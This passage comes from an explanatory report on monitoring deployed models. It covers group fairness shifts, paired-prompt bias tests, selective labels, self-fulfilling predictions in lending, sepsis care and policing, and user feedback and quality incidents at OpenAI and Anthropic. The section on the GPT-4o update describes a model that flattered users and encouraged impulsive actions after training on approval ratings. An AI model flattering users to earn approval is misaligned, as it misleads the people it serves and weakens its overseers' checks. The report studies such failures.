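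A selection gap between groups can also open when neither the model nor its error rates change. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows this happening when label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, affects one group more than another. Suppose a model approves 90% of people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, in both groups. With a 5% default rate, it approves 87% of applicants. If a factory closure raises the default rate to 15% in one group, the model approves 81% of that group. The selection gap is now 6 points, but the error-rate gap is still zero.

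Researchers have begun to test automatic alarms for such changes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used one that adds up over time how far a gap exceeds a limit of 0.1. It flagged nine of 21 combinations of model and dataset within two steps of deployment because their gaps were too large from the start. Another five set off the alarm seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and the remaining seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but not for long enough to trigger the alarm. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these counts don't measure how often real systems become unfair. *KAISEN*, which applied a similar method to error-rate gaps in clinical models, describes its work as an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

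### Paired prompts for language models

A chatbot's replies are usually not yes-or-no decisions, so selection rates are of little use. Researchers often use pairs of prompts that are identical except for a sign of the user's group. The lender could ask its chatbot the same question about a late payment under two names, repeating each version many times because replies vary at random. A consistent difference must then come from the names.

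In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and compared the replies to the same message under different user names. An AI judge looked for pairs of replies that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary a nurse. The researchers subtracted cases of the reverse pattern, which would be equally common if the differences were random. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but in over 2% when the oldest model was asked to write a story. The judge agreed well with human raters on gender and less well on race.

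OpenAI still uses a version of this test. For GPT-5.6, the company ran more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, then divided the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. This correction is rough, since results on OpenAI's other hard prompts were poor predictors of rates in ordinary traffic.

Names are only one sign of a person's group, and testing with other signs can produce different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled race through names, African American English, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and gender through all of these except dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one sign of race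 showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage. The same was true for gender in eight combinations. The result from a single sign would have differed from the majority result across signs in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black when the prompt contained each sign.

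| Sign in the prompt | Identified as Black |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.3% |
| First name | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% |

A test that uses names may therefore find little bias partly because the model often does not connect the name with a race. Dialect can affect replies even when the model does not connect it with a race. One of the smaller models never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its replies changed more with dialect than those of the other two.

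Paired tests of the same kind of decision can also disagree. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study of 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. It also cites a preregistered replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated applications one by one or ranked them mattered about as much as the names did.

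### Evidence from real conversations

Real conversations contain signs of identity that test designers may not think of, such as word choice and topic. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their age, sex, ethnicity and other details. They gave two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, each conversation followed by the same set of questions, whose right answers did not depend on who was asking. In some applications, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

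That figure probably overstates how often answers change in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the medical and legal questions on which the models were most uncertain. People in different groups may also have talked about different things. Tonneau and colleagues cite later work that found the topic of an earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice that followed. The study therefore shows that answers differed between groups, but not that the models were reacting to race or sex.

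Analysing the replies that users actually received is even more realistic, but the results are harder to interpret. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) first used controlled prompts, then examined Chinese-language conversations from WildChat. The assistant's replies showed more hostility to outsiders than the users' messages did, which suggests a pattern from the controlled test also occurs in use. But the conversations involved different models, and some groups came up much more often than others, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

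Paired prompts can show that a particular sign changes a reply, while real conversations can show which differences users encounter and how often. An operator can use one method to follow up on the other. If the lender noticed that its chatbot gave vaguer answers to customers who wrote in a dialect, it could rewrite a sample of their messages in standard English without changing their meaning, then compare the new replies. Clearer answers would mean that the chatbot was reacting to the wording. If the answers stayed vague, the cause would more likely be what those customers were asking about.

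## Why can recorded outcomes mislead a monitor?

Accurately recorded outcomes can still mislead a monitor about a model, because the model's predictions influence which outcomes the operator sees, and acting on those predictions can change the outcomes.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases on which the system or a person made a particular decision. The lender has labels only for the 5,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants whom it approves, and 5% of them default. If everyone it refused would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would be 2.5%. If everyone it refused would have defaulted, it would be 52.5%. When the lender approves a share $a$ of applicants and a share $d$ of those default, the general rule is

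$$a\,d \;\le\; P(\text{default}) \;\le\; a\,d + (1-a)$$

The width of this range is the share of applicants refused, so collecting more data under the same policy does not narrow it.

This makes it hard to judge a replacement model. Suppose the new model would approve 1,000 people the lender refused and 4,000 of the same borrowers, of whom 160 defaulted. Its default rate could be anywhere from 3.2% to 23.2%, so the lender can't tell whether the new model would improve on the current 5%.

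*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem using bail decisions, the main example in the original 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

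### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions to get a single estimate instead of a range. The first is that among applicants with the same recorded information, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. The second, called overlap, is that every type of applicant has some chance of approval. Under these assumptions, the lender could estimate the risk of refused applicants from approved ones with matching records.

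Many lenders would fail one of these conditions. If loan officers rely on impressions that nobody records, the people they refuse may be riskier than their records suggest. If software refuses everyone below a fixed score, unrecorded impressions play no part, but there are no loan outcomes below that score to learn from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers used no unrecorded information.

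Differences between decision-makers can reduce the uncertainty about missing outcomes. Suppose the lender assigns applications to officers at random, so that each officer sees a similar mix of people. One officer approves 50% of applicants, and 5% of those approved default. A more lenient officer approves 70%, and 8% of those approved default. The lenient officer's results put the default rate among all applicants between 5.6% and 35.6%, depending on how many of the rejected 30% would have defaulted. That range is 30 points wide, compared with 50 for the stricter officer.

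The lender can also use a method called contraction. It starts with the lenient officer's borrowers, whose outcomes are known, and uses the model to reject the riskiest until only 50% of the officer's applicants remain approved. The lender then compares the default rate of the remaining borrowers with that of the stricter officer's borrowers. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues used contraction to show that algorithms could outperform some judges. The lender can't use the method to learn about people whom even the lenient officer refuses.

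De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement between experts to fill in missing labels. For example, if several loan officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, the lender records those applicants as likely defaulters. This works if the officers are right, but these labels will contain any prejudice the officers share.

### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A performative effect is a change in outcomes caused by acting on a model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up, so a standard evaluation counts the correct warning as a false alarm.

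In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients and the model flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 40.

| | No extra treatment | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
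| Warnings that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Deteriorating patients the model flagged | 80% | 50% |

Each patient's score is the same in both columns, but a monitor that compared the columns would report a serious decline. Ansari, Baur and Admon produced the same effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) by adding simulated treatments to the records of a published hospital model. The model's measured AUROC was lower when doctors acted on its alerts more often and when the treatment worked better. A hospital that mistook such a drop for a fault in the model might stop using it even though it was saving lives.

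The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who believed that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later argued that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning with a measure called performative risk:

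$$\text{PR}(\theta) = E_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is its loss on a case, and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases once people act on that model's predictions. The usual formula uses a fixed $D$ instead of $D(\theta)$. Reference data from before release describe cases when nobody was acting on the model's predictions.

### Predictions that bring about their own confirmation

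Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a bank's estimate of a client's creditworthiness sets the interest rate, which changes the client's finances. Suppose two groups of borrowers would each default 5% of the time at the ordinary rate, but the lender's model wrongly marks one group as riskier. The lender charges that group a higher rate, which raises its default rate to 8%, so the records appear to confirm the model's prediction.

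In medicine, this can lead to deaths. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such cases, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for similar patients, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

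van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a standard accuracy check can miss this kind of harm. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre that used to give everyone radiotherapy decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

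Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of those with fast tumours survive. The new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours therefore causes 20 extra deaths, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

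A rise in AUROC can be a good or bad sign. It would indicate a benefit if the centre had previously treated nobody and treatment helped the patients it selected. The operator can conclude little from the rise without knowing how treatment changed.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, can also mislead a monitor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. The proof covers a simple setting in which a hospital treated everyone or no one before it had the model, then chose whom to treat by applying a cut-off to the model's predictions. In that setting, a monitor that required calibration to stay constant would approve only models that had no effect on outcomes.

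Some predictions affect treatment but not the outcome. If doctors withdraw care from a patient who was predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but the record looks the same as that of a patient care would have saved. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these cases also matter, because they prevent doctors from learning which predictions were right.

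### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied real example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The first version scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Independent results were worse. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies with over 900,000 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.65. Two of those studies came from Michigan and cover overlapping periods,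 so the pooled result probably counts some stays twice, but the third found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine other hospitals.

Part of the gap comes from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

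Timing matters even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a marker of severe illness) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers treated the first such order as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis, and measured the prediction models' accuracy at three cut-off times.

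| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. This is label leakage, as in the lender's column for reminder letters.

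Earlier predictions also have less data. To test this explanation, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores and patient history, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, less than the Epic model's did. Lack of data therefore explains some of the Epic model's drop, but probably not all of it. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that organisations using other workflows had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes.

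Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same encounters.

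The alerts were live during this test, so they could have influenced the labels. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one, and an untreated patient could never count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, and that doctors were already receiving alerts from the old version.

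Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on. The AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate test. The second version is clearly better than the first, though some of its measured accuracy still comes from predictions made after doctors had begun to investigate.

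### Decisions that determine the next training set

The errors above can grow if the operator retrains the model on outcomes that the model helped to produce. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this mathematically. In its simplest case, software uses past crime records to choose which of two areas a single officer visits each day.

They represent the records as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each area:

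1. The software draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A or $\lambda_B$ in area B.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the chance that the next ball added belongs to area A is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

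An area therefore gains balls both because it has more crime and because the officer has gone there more often. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B eventually approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting records and chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

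Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because those records do not depend on where the officer goes. If the 10% and 11% rates apply to both reported crimes and crimes the officer finds, and the two sources have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area A about 46% of visits, close to its 48% share of crime. If reported crimes have only 5% of the weight, area A gets 29% of visits.

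The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is a generous assumption about the police. The model is also very simple, and the supporting evidence comes from simulations. In one simulation, cited by Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac ran the PredPol policing software on drug crime in Oakland and compared its predictions with public health estimates of drug use. The software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. A monitor that checked its predictions only against recorded crime could have rated them accurate.

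Ensign and colleagues point out that loans and hiring have the same structure. Suppose a small group of applicants has a true default rate of 5%, but by bad luck 5 of its first 40 loans default. A result at least this bad would happen about 5% of the time. The retrained model estimates the group's risk at 12.5%, so the lender refuses everyone in it and gets no new repayment data to correct the estimate. If the group had looked too safe by luck, the lender would have kept lending and discovered the mistake. Mistaken refusals therefore last longer than mistaken approvals.

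In the hospital example, retraining could undo the model's benefit. Only 10% of flagged patients in the records deteriorate, so a model retrained on those records may rate their symptoms as low risk and stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop giving the treatment that had kept the figure low.

### Approving or withholding at random

The most reliable remedy is to make a few of the decisions at random. The lender could approve a random 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which is 50 a month. If 20% of the 600 borrowers approved this way in a year default, the estimated default rate for the group it would otherwise refuse is 20%, plus or minus 3 percentage points. The estimate for all applicants is then 12.5%, plus or minus about 1.6 points, instead of a range from 2.5% to 52.5%. This requires no assumption about what loan officers noticed, because the lender chose these borrowers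 at random.

Lending to 1% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse leads to about 10 defaults a month, and the lender must still wait a year for each label. An unaffordable loan can also leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. The lender can offer smaller loans or leave out the riskiest applicants, but the results will then not apply to full-sized loans or to the people left out. A 1% sample also provides little data on small groups. A group with 500 refusals a month would get only five of these loans, so the lender might choose a larger share from that group.

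Random visits would help the police in the same way, and reweighting can then correct the rest of the data. Software can divide each crime found by the chance that an officer would visit that area, so that an area no longer looks safe just because officers rarely went there. This works only if every area has some chance of a visit.

A hospital can do the equivalent by hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients. Doctors can still treat them on their own judgement, so the results show how well the model predicts outcomes under ordinary care. Ansari and colleagues explain that once alerts become part of standard care, hiding them may put patients at risk. Hiding a warning would be hard to justify if an effective treatment existed and staff had no other dependable way to notice the danger. Wong and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently, because the hospitals depended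 on them for care.

Hiding the output is easier to defend before a hospital adopts a model, when nobody knows whether it helps. Dutta and colleagues ran their silent evaluation at that stage. A hospital group could then run a cluster-randomised trial, giving the model to randomly chosen teams or wards and comparing their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether using a model is safe, because it measures patients' health instead of the model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

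### Recording what people did

An easier step is to record every prediction, who saw it, what they did and when. Kamran and colleagues could make their comparison only because the hospital had recorded the time of each order. The lender could similarly record the interest rate it charged, any change to the loan's terms and each time an officer overrode the score.

These records show where a model may have influenced an outcome, but not what would have happened otherwise. The lender learns nothing new from them about applicants it refused. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests discounting outcomes that the model influenced, but this leaves less data to learn from. In a hospital, the patients who remain in the data may also be those whom doctors judged to be in least danger.

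Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the problem worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with high risk. Ansari and colleagues explain that its predicted risk would then rise for the patients whose outcomes treatment had improved.

### Estimating what would have happened

Causal adjustment uses an estimate of the treatment's effect to work out what the outcomes would have been without the model. In the method of Ansari and colleagues, the model's effect on the rate of harm is

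$$CE(M) = CE_{\text{post}}\,P(I_{\text{post}}) - CE_{\text{pre}}\,P(I_{\text{pre}})$$

where $P(I)$ is the share of patients who receive the treatment and $CE$ the average change in risk that it causes among them, after and before release. The corrected share of alerts that were right is then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alert}) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(\text{alert})}$$

In the hospital example, nobody received the extra treatment before release. Afterwards, all 100 flagged patients did, and it reduced their risk by 30 percentage points. The model's effect is therefore −0.30 × 0.10, or −0.03. The corrected figure is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10, or 40%, the same as before release.

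In simulations, this method closely tracked the model's true performance. Without it, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. But the correction depends on knowing the treatment's effect. If the hospital estimated the effect at 35 points instead of 30, the corrected figure would be 45%, and a model that had got worse could look unchanged. Estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that every such influence has been recorded.

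The method also assumes that each patient receives one prediction and that the model affects care only through its alerts. It therefore does not directly fit the Epic model, which updates its scores throughout a stay.

The lender could use causal adjustment to estimate how higher interest rates affect defaults, especially if it had varied rates at random among similar borrowers. But it has no outcomes for applicants it always refuses, so it would have to lend to some of them or accept the range.

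## What do users' ratings and complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

Users can report a bad answer within seconds, long before most labels arrive, and their complaints have exposed faults that pre-release tests missed. But few users give feedback, those who do are not typical, and users can't report errors they don't notice.

### Who gives feedback?

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, but clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 2% of conversations and on 0.6% of turns. The sample left out anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, so it largely missed people who tried the tool and gave up.

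The developers gave more feedback in their follow-up messages than through the buttons. A language model detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, and negative reactions outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Nam and colleagues suggest that people often need to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by thanking the assistant.

Small pilots can get much higher response rates. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations, so they could not tell whether users had skipped the form for the rest or whether it did not apply.

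When response rates are low, a change in who responds can look like a change in quality. Suppose the lender's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 8% are wrong. Users rate 5% of the wrong answers, all thumbs-down, and 1% of the right ones, all thumbs-up. If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, and $r_w$ and $r_c$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers that users rate, the share of ratings that are negative is

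$$\frac{e\,r_w}{e\,r_w + (1-e)\,r_c}$$

The lender receives 40 negative and 92 positive ratings, so 30% of ratings are negative, although only 8% of answers are wrong. If the error rate doubles, the negative share rises to 49%. If the error rate stays the same but users become twice as likely to rate a wrong answer, perhaps because the lender made the rating button larger, the share rises to 47%. The lender could hardly distinguish these cases using the ratings alone.

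### Satisfaction and correctness

The calculation above assumes that users recognise every wrong answer. If they notice only half and treat the rest as correct, the share of negative ratings falls from 30% to 17% even though the chatbot hasn't improved. A customer who is wrongly told that a late payment won't affect her credit record may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined user ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted on the model's advice against their own values. Users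 in this last group often expressed regret.

This pattern suggests that people give lower ratings when they recognise the harm. It does not show that the harmful content made them like the conversation, because the researchers could not see how the same people would have rated a different reply.

When users do notice a fault, their comments can help a model fix it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. The larger model fixed 89% of the answers when it saw the criticism and 70% when it did not. The smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate, because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with a human on real conversations. It agreed well on a separate set of answers with planted errors, where criticism raised the larger model's success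 rate from 86.3% to 95.6%.

But not every criticism points to a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter the comments, and it classified only 47.9% as applicable to anyone asking the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a preference, and the original recipe may have been fine.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had looked good in offline tests and a small A/B test. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because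 users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

In OpenAI's early assessment, users' ratings had also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not measure how much of the effect came from the ratings. Training on the ratings also made the A/B test a weaker check, because the test judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down too, and a model trained to earn approval can earn more of it without giving better answers.

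OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and spent the next two days monitoring use and feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models before launch.

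### Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models:

- From August 5, software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how traffic was distributed on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
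- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, a change to how Claude selects each piece of text exposed a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable choice. Engineers had removed an older workaround that had been hiding it.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others saw no change. Their reports therefore seemed to contradict one another.

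Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

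The company deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, after 30 days. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

### How an average hides a partial fault

If a fault affects a share $s$ of requests and lowers their success rate by $d$ percentage points, the overall success rate falls by $s \times d$ points. For example, if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and their success rate drops from 80% to 60%, the overall rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points.

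The table shows how many test tasks a developer would need before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Share of tasks on the faulty server | Fall in average success | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | About 980,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | About 2,600 |
| 100% | 20 points | About 80 |

Testing each type of server separately would therefore find the fault with very few tasks, but a test that never used the faulty servers would miss it no matter how many tasks it included.

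A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect from the total number of complaints. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day and users complain about 0.1% of them, or 100 a day. Chance alone would make that count vary between about 80 and 120. If a faulty server handles 0.8% of requests and users complain about 0.5% of its answers, the fault adds only about three complaints a day. But if the developer knows which server produced each answer, it will count about 28 complaints a week from the faulty server, compared with the 5.6 expected if the server were working normally.

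*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a system of this kind that OpenAI built for its coding tool Codex. Complaints had increased since September 2025, although staff had seen no immediate evidence of a decline, either when using Codex themselves or in the main product metrics. OpenAI expanded a feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and moved all employees to the same setup as customers.

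The investigation found several small problems but no large one that explained a steady decline. Tests showed that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex, and in a growing share of sessions the software replaced earlier messages with a summary, which lowered accuracy when it happened repeatedly. Some users may therefore have been right that their results had worsened, even though the model had not changed.

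### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

Anthropic received another wave of complaints in early 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, attributes the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Result of earlier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly lower scores, much faster replies |
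| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

With the first change, Anthropic accepted a small loss of quality, which its tests had correctly shown, because it thought the extra speed was worth it. Users disliked the change and said they would rather have better answers by default and choose faster ones for simple tasks. User satisfaction is the right evidence for a question of preference like this.

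The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps and began to repeat itself. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code to review, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

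The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single drop among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears in both models.

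Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. The checks on live servers it had promised in 2025 probably would not have caught these faults, because they were in Claude Code and related products rather than in the servers that run the model.

### What users found and what tests confirmed

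In both Anthropic cases, users noticed a decline that the company's tests had missed or understated. Their reports rarely identified the cause, and some described symptoms of different faults as a single problem. Engineers found the causes by reproducing bugs, comparing versions and removing one change at a time. Anthropic says the 2026 fixes were possible because people used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

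The GPT-4o case is different because many users liked the fault. Users are annoyed when a coding agent forgets its plan, but they may not mind when a chatbot praises a bad plan. Rising complaints are therefore better evidence of a fault than rising approval is of an improvement.

These cases cannot show how often users catch faults that tests miss. Companies published these accounts after complaints had become hard to ignore. Faults that tests caught before release would not have led to such complaints, and faults that neither users nor tests noticed are missing from the accounts.

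### Later complaints in 2026

Another incident soon followed the same pattern. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of Codex acknowledged on May 15, 2026, that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and announced a complete fix the next day.

Other complaints are too vague to investigate. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person replied that they had seen no decline and asked which of five available versions of GPT-5 the complaint was about.

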